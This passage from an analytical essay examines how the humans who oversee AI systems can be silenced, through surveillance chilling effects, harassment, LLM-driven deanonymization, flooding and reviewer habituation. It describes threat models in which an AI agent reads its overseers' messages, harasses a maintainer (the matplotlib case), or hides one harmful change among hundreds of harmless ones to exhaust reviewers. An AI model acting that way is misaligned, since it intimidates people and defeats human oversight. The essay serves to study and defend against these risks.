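In a survey Penney published in 2017, respondents said how different kinds of threat would affect what they did online. A new law about online speech, with no sign that anyone would enforce it against them, had the least effect. Monitoring by the government or an internet company had more, and a legal threat addressed to the respondent personally had the most. Penney concludes that the more personal a threat is, the greater its chilling effect.

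Penney fitted a quadratic curve to the averages for three levels of personalisation. A quadratic can pass through any three averages, so the order of the results is more informative than the curve. But the order is also compatible with Schauer's theory. A law that nobody seems to be enforcing implies a low q, and a letter from a lawyer implies a high one, so people who calculated would also react most to the letter.

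The survey suggests that, for protecting overseers, general policies matter less than individual messages. A stern page on confidentiality in an employee handbook may have little effect on a reviewer, while a short email from the legal department about the report she is writing could stop her, even if it contains no threat.

Other surveys and interviews covered people whose work makes them more like overseers. Penney cites a 2013 survey for the writers' organisation PEN American Center in which 28 per cent of writers said they had cut back on or avoided certain online activities because they feared surveillance. He also cites research by Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz and Jonathan Cable, who found that political activists held back from some activities after the Snowden leaks. This finding is notable because activists have usually already accepted some personal risk.

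### Objections to the evidence

Courts and scholars have often doubted that chilling effects are significant. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed the chilling effects of government surveillance as "self-inflicted injuries" and too speculative to support a lawsuit. Suneal Bedi complains that the legal community treats the chilling effect as self-evident although there is little or no empirical research behind it. The studies of Wikipedia and Google provide some evidence that surveillance has this effect. There is less evidence for the older claim that vague laws silence people, and Penney himself thinks this effect is usually weak.

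Another objection is that people soon get used to surveillance and go back to their old habits. Wikipedia traffic was still falling when Penney's data ended, 14 months after the leaks. This is evidence against a scare that lasted only a few weeks, but the data don't cover the years that followed. Sherif's participants kept to their group's answer after the group had gone, which suggests one way that silence could outlast its cause. But people care much more about their jobs than about a guess about a point of light, so they may be quicker to abandon a habit that stops them from doing their jobs.

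Surveys have a different weakness, which is that people may not do what they say they would. Respondents risk nothing by saying they would defy an imagined legal threat, and others may exaggerate their fear because they disapprove of surveillance. Traffic data avoid this problem by recording behaviour, and experiments avoid the problem of outside events. All three methods point in the same direction, which is more convincing than a result from any one of them, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how large the effect is.

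People may also move their activity elsewhere instead of giving it up. Mark Rosso and colleagues found that more people used DuckDuckGo, a search engine that collects less personal information, after the Snowden leaks. Some of the missing Google searches may have happened on DuckDuckGo. Overseers could similarly raise their worries in private messages instead of the company's reporting system. The person with the authority to act on those worries might then never hear about them.

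Some of the psychology behind Penney's theory is also uncertain. He discusses experiments in which a picture of watching eyes made people behave more honestly or generously, although they knew nobody was there. He acknowledges that later studies and reviews have cast doubt on this result in some settings. His theory doesn't depend on the result, because other research has found that real observers change people's behaviour, but the doubts are a reason to be cautious about claims that the slightest hint of surveillance will silence people.

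### When an AI system does the watching

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examine six AI systems that governments have used for surveillance, policing or military purposes. They note that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and say that this creates chilling effects, though their study compares how the systems were built and run and does not measure how people reacted.

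Suppose a company's security team can read 200 of the 20,000 messages that staff send each day. If an employee writes one message expressing a worry, there is a 1 per cent chance that the team will read it. If an AI system reads every message, the chance that it will be read is 100 per cent. Employees who weigh this risk would become more careful if they thought the system might pass their messages to someone hostile.

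On Penney's account, the effect is harder to predict. The employee now knows she is being watched, but she may not know what the system looks for, how long it keeps her words or who sees its conclusions. A human supervisor's reactions give her some idea of what is acceptable. With an AI system, she might rely instead on what her colleagues write, and they may be equally unsure.

Penney and others have also studied how people respond when software sends them notices that they have broken copyright law, and Penney lists this research among the evidence for chilling effects. These notices are both automated and personal. If his 2017 survey is a good guide, AI systems that can write to each person should have a greater chilling effect than cameras or keyword lists.

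People who oversee an AI system may be watched by that system. An AI agent that manages a team's email can read what the team writes about restricting or replacing it. A team that knows of Anthropic's blackmail tests has some reason to be careful. Its members might discuss the agent less, or only in person, even if the agent is well behaved. The organisation would then have fewer written records of problems with the agent, and staff in other offices would be less likely to learn of them. Teams would have much less reason for this caution if they discussed the agent on channels it can't read.

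### Overseers who have a duty to speak

Overseers should be harder to silence than the people in these studies, who had no duty to read about dirty bombs on Wikipedia or give a political opinion on Facebook. A safety evaluator who finds a dangerous fault usually has to report it, so staying silent can also have consequences for them.

Let s be the penalty that an overseer expects from her employer or profession if she keeps quiet. She then reports when

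pV > c + qL − s

In the starting example, doubling q to 0.2 raised her expected loss from acting to 25, and she stayed silent. Suppose she would lose 60 if someone discovered her silence, and the chance of that is 10 per cent. Then s, her expected loss from staying silent, is 6, the net loss from acting falls to 19, and she reports. But this penalty works only if someone can show that she knew about the fault. If she could avoid the penalty by never opening the log, a strict duty to report might discourage her from looking.

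If people conform, it matters more whether the duty to report is a real norm or only a written one. Psychologists distinguish between what people say is right and what they do, and Penney reports that people are influenced more by whichever norm they are focusing on at the time. A sign against littering, for example, may draw attention away from the litter on the ground. A reminder of the duty to report could work the same way if it appeared when an evaluator was deciding whether to sign off on a system. Most such duties are also vague. An evaluator who has to report "serious" concerns must decide what is serious, and if she isn't sure, she may look at what her colleagues have let pass.

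Monitoring staff more closely could increase or reduce reporting, depending on who they think is reading their work and what they think that person wants. If evaluators believe that a board that cares about safety will read their work, the wish to avoid disapproval gives them a reason to report. They might say less if they thought the main reader was an executive waiting to release the product.

Overseers are also much easier to identify than Wikipedia readers. A reader is one of millions, but perhaps only three people have access to a particular log. If one of them reports what it contains, the other two will know a colleague did it, and management could guess which one from who had been asking questions. An overseer in that position knows that an anonymous reporting channel gives her little protection. She would be safer if more people could see the log.

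## Exposure and harassment that drive people offline

Once people know who an overseer is, they can attack her personally. They may insult her, threaten her family, spread rumours, or publish her home address and other private details (doxxing). These attacks make her life unpleasant without rebutting what she reported, and she can often get some relief by closing her accounts, dropping the subject or changing jobs.

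Scientists, journalists and public officials all report exposure and harassment. It is less clear how many withdraw because of it, since most surveys ask people how they feel or what they might do, and only a few studies have checked what they did. Nearly all of this evidence concerns human attackers, so its relevance to a misaligned AI depends on whether AI can do the same things and how much that would cost.

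### How one attack affects many people

The cost of an attack falls mainly on the overseer who made the report, but her colleagues see what happened to her.

Suppose one of those colleagues knows of 20 people who reported problems, two of whom suffered retaliation. She estimates q, the chance of retaliation, at 2 in 20, or 0.1. In the starting example of the reporting condition, she reports only while q is below 0.15, so she would still act. An attack on another person who reported raises her estimate to 3 in 21, or about 0.14, and a second raises it to 4 in 22, or about 0.18. Those two attacks silence her and everyone else who has kept the same count, however many people that is.

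Her estimate of the risk may already be too high, because people talk about attacks and rarely mention reports that went smoothly. If she had heard about only half of the 18 uneventful cases, she would count 2 attacks in 11 cases, or 0.18, and would already be staying silent. An organisation could correct this by telling its staff about reports that caused no trouble.

Attacks can also deter people from taking a job, as in Dal Bó and colleagues' model of threats against officials. This effect may be strongest for senior posts. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* cites a 2021 survey in which 23 per cent of American public health workers reported bullying, threats or harassment because of their jobs. In surveys of public health leaders, the figure was about 40 per cent. Capable deputies who notice the difference have a reason to turn down a promotion,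 and a survey of current leaders would not include those who did.

### Scientists and journalists

In 2021, the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had discussed COVID-19 in the media or on social media. According to Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (2021), seven in ten had experienced negative consequences. Nearly a quarter had received threats of violence, and about one in seven death threats. More than 40 per cent reported emotional or psychological distress, and 30 per cent felt their reputation had suffered.

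These figures are better evidence of what scientists endure for speaking publicly than of how many stopped. All 321 respondents had already spoken in public, so the survey missed anyone who saw what happened to them and declined every interview. Scientists with bad experiences may also have been more likely to respond.

In 2020, the International Center for Journalists surveyed and interviewed more than 850 women journalists for *The Chilling*, a study published by UNESCO. Digital Watch's *Research highlights trends in online violence against women journalists* reports that 20 per cent had responded to online abuse by withdrawing from all online interaction. The journalists were describing what they had already done, which is better evidence than a prediction of what they would do, though nobody checked their accounts.

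A 2025 survey for UN Women repeated some of the questions. Its results appear in two *Tipping point* reports, by Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues (2025) and Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026). In these reports, "online violence" includes harassment, threats, doxxing and faked images.

| What women journalists reported | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Online violence in the course of their work | 73% | 75% |
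| Offline abuse or attacks that they connected with it | 20% | 42% |
| Censoring themselves on social media because of it | 30% | 45% |
| Reporting online violence to the police | 11% | 22% |
| Taking legal action | 8% | 14% |

The share who had experienced online violence hardly changed, but the share who censored themselves rose by half. Perhaps the abuse has become more frightening, since twice as many now connect it with trouble offline. The rise could also come partly from differences in who answered, because both surveys recruited through professional networks instead of sampling at random. Posetti and colleagues say the results are not generalisable.

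Only 22 per cent of the journalists in the 2025 survey said they censored themselves at work, about half the share who did so on social media. People who go quiet online therefore often still speak freely at work. A safety evaluator who deletes her accounts can still file her reports, but an outside critic who does the same may lose her only means of putting pressure on a developer.

The rise in police reports and legal action shows that some targets fight back. But only 10 per cent of the women in the 2025 survey who had gone to the police said it led to charges, and 24 per cent said the police made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects, which is presumably what their attackers wanted.

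### Officials who thought about leaving

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, received survey responses about abuse from 354 American state legislators and 1,744 local officeholders for *Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders* (Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Among the legislators, 43 per cent had received threats during their current term or the campaign before it. Among the local officeholders, 39 per cent said that abuse had made them less willing to run for re-election, including 48 per cent of women and 34 per cent of men. Harassment might therefore change who holds office even if it hardly changes how many people leave.

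Only 21 per cent of the legislators surveyed said that abuse had made them less willing to advocate contentious policies, but 53 per cent believed it had deterred colleagues from taking on controversial issues. Some may not have wanted to admit that they were afraid. But legislators could also answer yes about their colleagues if they had just one in mind, so the higher figure doesn't mean that half of all legislators hold back.

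Kelly Cassidy, a state representative in Illinois, told researchers that she had decided not to lead bills on gun regulation because her children were too young and the threats too common. She remained in office, so a count of officials who left office would not have included her.

Abuse sometimes backfired. Another legislator said that when her opponent's supporters called her a terrorist, a group of older, mostly right-leaning voters she visited became protective of her. It probably helped that they had already met her. Most people who evaluate AI systems have no constituents to defend them, and the public doesn't know their names.

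### Officials who left

Researchers have counted how many election officials left their jobs, which allows a better comparison between words and actions. These officials are also overseers, because they check a process whose losers may want a different result.

The Brennan Center invited 8,760 local election officials to take its 2026 survey, according to the slides for *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026), but fewer than one in ten (834) replied. *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026) reports that 32 per cent of respondents said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse, down from 38 per cent the year before. More than half worried that intimidation would make it harder to keep or recruit election workers.

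In a Brennan Center survey, 11 per cent of local election officials said they were very or somewhat likely to leave their jobs before the November 2024 presidential election. Portland State University's *How Are The Stewards of Democracy Doing?* describes another pre-election survey, in which 14 per cent had considered leaving over safety in the past year. Nearly half knew of someone who had left partly out of fear, though many of them may have been thinking of the same few people.

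About two in five of the officials who ran the 2020 election had left before the 2024 cycle, according to Parks (2025), in *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*. This is weak evidence of a mass flight from harassment, because turnover was rising long before 2020. It was 28 per cent in 2004, 39 per cent in 2022 and 41 per cent in 2024. Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover*, which covers 18,644 officials, describes a steady rise over two decades with only a slight uptick after 2020. Governing adds that turnover includes retirement, illness, lost elections and every other reason for a change of official.

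A rough calculation gives some idea of how much harassment could have added to turnover. Governing reports that turnover rose 5 per cent between 2020 and 2022. If that means percentage points, turnover in 2020 was about 34 per cent, and it had been rising by less than one point every two years. At that pace it would have reached about 35 or 36 per cent in 2024, but the actual figure was five or six points higher. Harassment can explain only part of that excess, because the pandemic and other changes after 2020 also contributed, though it may also have caused some of the earlier departures.

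The national pattern suggests that harassment played a somewhat larger role. Parks reports that the trend was especially strong in large jurisdictions, which were often the focus of false claims about the 2020 election. Large offices may also have been harder to work in for other reasons, but a general rise in retirements would not obviously have affected them most.

Elections continued to work. Almost nine in ten voters thought the 2024 election was run well, and close to 60 per cent of those who replaced the people who left had already worked in elections. Replacing people would be harder in a field where few have experience, which is probably true of evaluating advanced AI.

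Public health officials seem to have fared worse. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* (Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge, 2026) analysed 50 newspaper articles about the pandemic and found 87 incidents of harassment and 28 resignations. One director resigned to protect her children, but she also had a promising job offer as a nurse, which shows how hard it can be to attribute a resignation to one cause. The ratio of resignations to incidents doesn't measure how often harassment succeeds, because newspapers report dramatic cases and the search terms for the articles included "resign" and "quit".

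### What Wikipedia editors did after abuse

*Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) measured editors' activity directly instead of asking about their intentions. The researchers used software to find the toxic comments among 57 million left on editors' personal discussion pages in six languages, then counted the days on which each recipient edited Wikipedia before and after. They compared these recipients with editors who had been equally active but had received a non-toxic comment.

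On the English edition, a toxic comment was associated with a loss of about 1.2 active days over the next 100 days, compared with 1.9 on the French edition and 0.3 on the Italian. These averages combine many editors who carried on as before with some who left for good. On all six editions, editors were more likely to leave after a toxic comment, however many contributions they had made. Newcomers were the most likely to leave. On the English edition, 47 per cent of editors left after their first contribution, while those who had reached 100 contributions had a 0.7 per cent risk of leaving.

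The comparison can't prove that the comments caused the losses, because an editor who attracts abuse may already be in a dispute that would have made her leave anyway. Smirnov and colleagues gave the published version the more cautious title *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*.

They also simulated 1,000 editors joining on the same day. About 200 stayed for the long term under normal conditions, but almost none did in a toxic environment. The simulation exaggerates the danger because editors in the toxic version always left at the rate seen after a toxic comment, as though every contribution drew abuse. But it does show how a small extra chance of leaving adds up when people face it repeatedly.

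People who witness harassment may withdraw too. Smirnov and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia contributors, in which 20 per cent of those who had witnessed harassment said they had stopped contributing for a while and 5 per cent said they had stopped altogether. The survey was voluntary, so people who cared about harassment may have been more likely to respond.

### The falling cost of finding someone

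Many people who criticise powerful organisations online rely on a pseudonym. An investigator could often have identified them, but it would have taken hours, and few critics were worth that effort.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI has reduced the work of identifying the people behind online accounts. Their largest test of AI agents with web access used the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67 per cent) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

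People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists it tried, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to link the same person's accounts across film discussions on Reddit. When they set their system so that 99 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, it found only 2.8 per cent of the true matches.

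The risk therefore depends heavily on what a person writes about. Someone who discusses films reveals little, but an anonymous safety researcher who mentions a former employer and an unusual technical problem is more like the interviewed scientists. Models have also improved since these tests.

At $4 per attempt, an attacker could try to identify 1,000 pseudonymous critics for $4,000, without first deciding which of them were important. If the success rate were the same as for the scientists, most attempts would fail, but the attacker would still expose about 270 people. The attacker would also sometimes name the wrong person, but harassing that person could still frighten others who didn't know it was a mistake.

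An organisation that promises anonymity to people who report problems should therefore consider whether the details in their reports could identify them. If a detailed account of a specialist's work becomes public, removing her name may no longer protect her.

### Attacks written for one person

Posetti and colleagues say that generative AI has also made believable abusive content much easier and cheaper to create, though they give no prices. In the 2025 survey, 24 per cent of the women said that, to the best of their knowledge, online violence against them had involved AI. The true share could be higher or lower, because it is often impossible to tell whether a person or a model wrote an insult. Six per cent of the women had been the target of deepfakes or other manipulated images.

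People presumably carried out most of these attacks, using AI as a tool. Much less is known about agents that harass someone on their own initiative. On 14 November 2026, Matias (2026), who studies online communities, asked on social media for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. He linked to one case, the attack on the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh nine months earlier. His post doesn't prove that no catalogue exists, but the fact that a specialist had to ask suggests that nobody can yet say with much confidence how common such attacks are or how often they work.

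### Whether cheap attacks lose their sting

There is a good argument that this kind of intimidation will become less effective over time. An accusation does damage because people think it might be true, and they will think so less often once they know a machine can fabricate one in seconds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 in 100 officials have done something seriously wrong, and that half of the guilty and 1 in 100 of the innocent face a public accusation. About 72 per cent of accusations are then true, and a sensible reader would take them seriously. If easy fabrication raises the share of innocent officials who are accused to 20 in 100, only about 12 per cent of accusations are true, and the same reader would mostly ignore them. Whether people really adjust in this way remains to be tested.

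Shambaugh's experience partly supports the argument. On The Shamblog, he writes that he already knew his attacker was an AI agent, so he didn't take its 1,100-word post for the work of an obsessive person who might hurt him. He had also removed his personal information from data brokers' lists, and he had hours free that day to write a reply. He expects later targets to be less prepared.

Disbelief also doesn't protect people from accurate information. A correct home address is just as dangerous when a machine publishes it. A faked sexual image can humiliate someone even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Some harm also comes from people who act on what they read. Of the election officials who had received threats, 65 per cent had received them in person, and a target can't dismiss these as fake. An AI system can't visit someone's office, but it could publish something that gives a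 person a reason to go there.

Harassment can also work through the target's employer, who may want the trouble to stop even without believing the accusations. If complaints about a reviewer arrive every week, her manager may move her to quieter work without deciding whether any of them are true. Employers could prevent this by agreeing in advance that anonymous complaints will not affect anyone's duties until someone has checked them.

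Widespread disbelief would also make true accusations less effective. An overseer who published a genuine log of an AI system's misconduct would face readers who had learned to assume that such material is fake. In the reporting condition, the attacks would then do less to raise L, the loss she expects from retaliation, but they would lower p, the chance that her report makes a difference. She would need a way to prove that the log was real, such as a copy that an independent body received and signed when the system produced the log.

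## Overload and resignation

Overseers can also stop acting even when nobody has frightened them. In the reporting condition, overload mainly raises c, the effort of acting, while resignation lowers p, the chance that acting makes a difference.

### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three methods the Chinese government uses to censor the internet. Fear means punishing people for what they read or write. Friction means making information harder to reach, without punishing those who reach it anyway. Flooding means publishing so much distracting material that people don't find or discuss what the government wants to hide.

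Fear has the disadvantage that people notice it. Roberts compared pairs of similar users who had written similar posts, where censors had deleted only one post in each pair. The users whose posts were deleted were more likely to keep writing about the subject and to complain about censorship. She found that the government uses fear mainly against people with a wide audience, such as journalists and activists.

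Friction seems to work on almost everyone else. In 2014, about 1.7 per cent of internet users in Hong Kong posted on Twitter each day. In mainland China, where the government blocked the site but people could get round the block, the figure was 0.2 per cent. Only 5 per cent of urban residents in a 2015 survey had ever got round such blocks, and most of the rest said they didn't know how or had no reason to. But some may have been unwilling to admit fear in a survey, and mainland users also had a popular Chinese alternative to Twitter. Weekends provide better evidence because fewer censors work then. Posts written on a Friday stay up longer, and people discuss sensitive events for longer if they happen at a weekend. Fear can't easily explain this, because the penalties don't change at weekends.

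The evidence that governments use flooding is clearer than the evidence on how well it works. Roberts matched near-identical newspaper stories with leaked propaganda instructions and found that coordinated coverage was most common at sensitive times. Leaked emails from a local propaganda department suggest that its paid commenters tried to prevent arguments rather than win them.

Friction raises c for an overseer. Flooding also raises c, because she has to find the real problem among the false ones, and lowers p, because her report competes with many others for attention. In the starting example, she has no reason to act if c rises from 5 to 7 and p falls from 0.2 to 0.17, though neither change alone would stop her.

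Neither method changes q, the chance of retaliation. They also give her little reason to suspect an adversary, because a long form or a full inbox, unlike a threat, is rarely evidence that something is wrong. Roberts similarly told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that both methods redirect people without making the censorship obvious.

Friction fails in a crisis, when people want information badly enough to go to some trouble for it. Roberts calls this its "Achilles heel" in Stanford REAP's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. Overseers would probably also put up with a lot of paperwork to report an obvious disaster. Friction is more likely to stop them from reporting small, ambiguous problems, which may be the only early warning they get.

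### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public whether it should repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. Investigators for the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel (2021) of the Associated Press. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 8.5 million came from a campaign funded by broadband companies, and that a single college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million. Together, these two sources produced about nine in ten of the fake comments.

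If an official spent 30 seconds on each comment, reading all 22 million would take about 183,000 hours, or 90 years of full-time work. The four million genuine comments would take about 17 years. The actual workload was smaller, because officials can group identical comments and only have to consider each argument once. Grouping would be less useful against a language model, which can word every comment differently.

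The fakes also affected people who wrote genuine comments, because an official who picked comments at random would have found a genuine one less than one time in five. But it is hard to show that the fakes changed the decision. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that fake comments came from both sides, and that the FCC's chairman already favoured repeal.

### Overload at curl

Open-source software depends on maintainers, often volunteers, who read the bug reports and code changes that strangers send them. AI has made both much easier to produce. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a data transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations, whose lead developer is Daniel Stenberg.

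From 2019, curl paid people who found security flaws. *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026), a column on open-source projects that restrict outside contributions, reports that this bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The project then received a wave of worthless AI-generated reports. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, required people to declare whether they had used AI, but most soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also tried public shaming, which LWN reports worked only to some degree. He ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

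| Period | Security reports to curl | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Fewer than half as many as in 2025 | Over 15% |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
| From March 2026 | About double 2025 | 15–16% |

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports were no longer a problem. Most reports still came from people using AI, but they were now good, and there were twice as many.

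Good reports can exhaust maintainers more than bad ones, because real vulnerabilities also have to be fixed and announced. Suppose that checking any report takes two hours, and that fixing and announcing a real vulnerability takes ten more. A hundred reports with five real vulnerabilities would then take 250 hours, and two hundred reports with 30 real ones would take 700. Stenberg's account fits this pattern. In *The pressure* (2026), he wrote that curl was getting more than one report a day, that he spent nearly all his time on them, and that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

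The project then refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg judged the pause a success in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), because the maintainers felt better within days and caught up on neglected work. They had expected a flood of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026* counted only seven in the first week.

The pause also carried a risk. *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the announcement, warned that the maintainers would not read about any emergency until August unless the person reporting it had a paid support contract. Nothing serious seems to have come up. But that autumn, a report of a more dangerous flaw led curl to move up its October release, which Stenberg expected to fix 22 vulnerabilities. If that report had arrived in early July, it could have gone unread for a month.

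### Projects that close their doors

Other projects have had similar trouble. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Those running large projects estimated that nearly a third of the code changes they received were low quality or AI-generated, and they worried more about burnout than about the code. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that the number of changes maintainers labelled as AI "slop" peaked in May 2026. The decline since then could mean that the problem is easing, or that tired maintainers have stopped adding the label.

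Many projects have restricted who can contribute. In February 2026, GitHub (2026), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, began letting projects refuse changes from outsiders. The web browser Ladybird stopped accepting them altogether in June, according to codenote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*. Outright bans on AI-generated contributions are less common. Chiang cites a website that tracks the policies of 221 projects, 24 of which have such a ban. Overload isn't the only motive. Latent Space describes projects that no longer want outsiders' code because their own AI agents can write it.

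These restrictions reduce c for maintainers by raising it for everyone else. Chiang is most concerned about a GitHub setting that stops outsiders from opening bug reports, because people who don't write code use those reports to tell a project about problems. If an AI company's safety team closed its reporting form for a month, the team would get the same relief but hear about fewer problems.

Automated screening is a less drastic solution. Chiang notes that code changes never overwhelmed curl's maintainers the way security reports did, because the maintainers don't have to look at a change until it has passed about 200 automated tests.

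### Reviewers who approve more and check less

People who supervise AI coding agents can approve things without reading them properly, which curl's maintainers mostly couldn't do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, in which 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write. In the same survey, 64 per cent often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without close review.

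Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might have both heard of more incidents and approved more. The sample wasn't random and the developers were describing their own habits, but the result is a reason to doubt that more warnings would make reviewers more careful.

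In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code during 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between people's first reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

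Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had grown used to approving code and were inspecting it less. They admit the agents may have improved, but argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the code would have kept inspecting it as closely. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, which weakens this argument.

A test with commands known to be dangerous avoids that problem. Hyrax, a software company, reports that human testers in an Anthropic study stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89 per cent. Anthropic published the comparison in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* to explain why its coding agent would ask for permission less often, so it had a product decision to defend. But the decline within a session is consistent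 with testers growing tired or bored.

Skipping a check can be reasonable each time even if the habit is dangerous. If one prompt in 500 is harmful and a proper check takes 20 seconds, a reviewer has to spend nearly three hours, on average, to find one harmful prompt. Any single prompt is very unlikely to be harmful, but checking it always takes effort. Hyrax also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. People may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. An organisation might therefore get better oversight by asking people to make a few important decisions instead of hundreds of trivial ones.

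Supervising agents for a long time may also make people worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseers who rely on agents lose the skills they need to notice mistakes. If so, p falls because the overseer really has become less likely to catch anything.

### Resignation

A month off can help someone who is overworked, but it does little for someone who thinks the work is pointless. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow described this attitude among internet users in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), defining digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. It is easy to mistake for indifference because resigned and indifferent users both click "accept". In an earlier American survey by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, 58 per cent of respondents wanted control over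 what marketers could learn about them and had also come to accept that they had little.

Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage resignation, for example with privacy policies that few people can understand. An organisation could unintentionally encourage it in its overseers by acknowledging every report with a form letter and never telling them what happened next.

Resignation can also outlast its cause. Suppose an overseer thinks p, the chance that a report leads to a change, is 0.1, but a new manager has raised it to 0.3. If she made five reports, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one led to a change, and she would probably revise her estimate. But in the starting example, an overseer who thinks p is 0.1 doesn't report, so she never learns that it has risen.

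The psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier now think that such passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals learn that they have control. *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016) reversed their earlier theory, learned helplessness, which psychologists had used to explain passivity. In experiments in the 1960s, Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs couldn't prevent, and many later failed to escape shocks that they could have avoided. The researchers concluded at the time that the dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered.

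Much of the evidence for the new account comes from studies of rats' brains, so it may not fully apply to safety evaluators. If it does, removing the obstacles that made an overseer give up won't be enough, and she will also need to see her own reports succeed. An organisation could give new staff a small problem that they can report and see fixed in their first weeks.

People who think the course of AI is inevitable may put p near zero. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether this makes them less willing to act. A survey that found both the belief and an unwillingness to act wouldn't show which came first, because people who have already decided to do nothing may adopt the belief to justify it. The belief also applies to some acts more than others. Someone who is sure that nobody can stop the development of powerful AI can still think that reporting one faulty system will get it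 fixed.

Stenberg, for example, wrote in *The pressure* that he had "no illusions" that companies using curl would do much more to help. But he kept fixing vulnerabilities because he could see that each fix improved curl.

### Deliberate and accidental exhaustion

The Chinese government floods the internet on purpose. In most other cases, the intent is less clear. The broadband companies wanted their position to look popular, but Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the companies directly knew their contractors were faking comments. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) suspects that many contributors want to impress employers. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026) thinks that most are trying to help. The companies and contributors could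 exhaust overseers without intending to.

A misaligned system could deliberately exhaust its reviewers, perhaps by hiding one harmful change among hundreds of harmless ones. The reviewers would see a long queue of plausible work, just as they would with a well-behaved agent that is very productive.

Looking for suspicious patterns is of limited help in identifying deliberate floods. Suppose that one flood in 100 is deliberate, and that 60 per cent of deliberate floods and 10 per cent of accidental ones fall on the reviewers of the most sensitive code. A flood that falls on those reviewers then has only about a 6 per cent chance of being deliberate.

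An organisation can protect its reviewers before it knows the cause. It can limit how much work an agent submits and hold that work until someone has reviewed it. Colleagues who need the work will press reviewers to hurry, so the limit has to be low enough for reviewers to keep up.

Such a limit may also help reviewers judge the agent's intent. A well-behaved agent should submit less when told to. If the same volume of work starts arriving through new accounts, that is much better evidence of misconduct than the original flood of submissions.

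## How individual silence becomes collective inaction

Most overseers have colleagues who could also raise the alarm, but frightening a single overseer can still achieve a lot if each person's decision to speak up depends on what the others do.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) used riots to study decisions of this kind. Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins. At that point the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks, for example because the police are less likely to arrest any one member of a large crowd.

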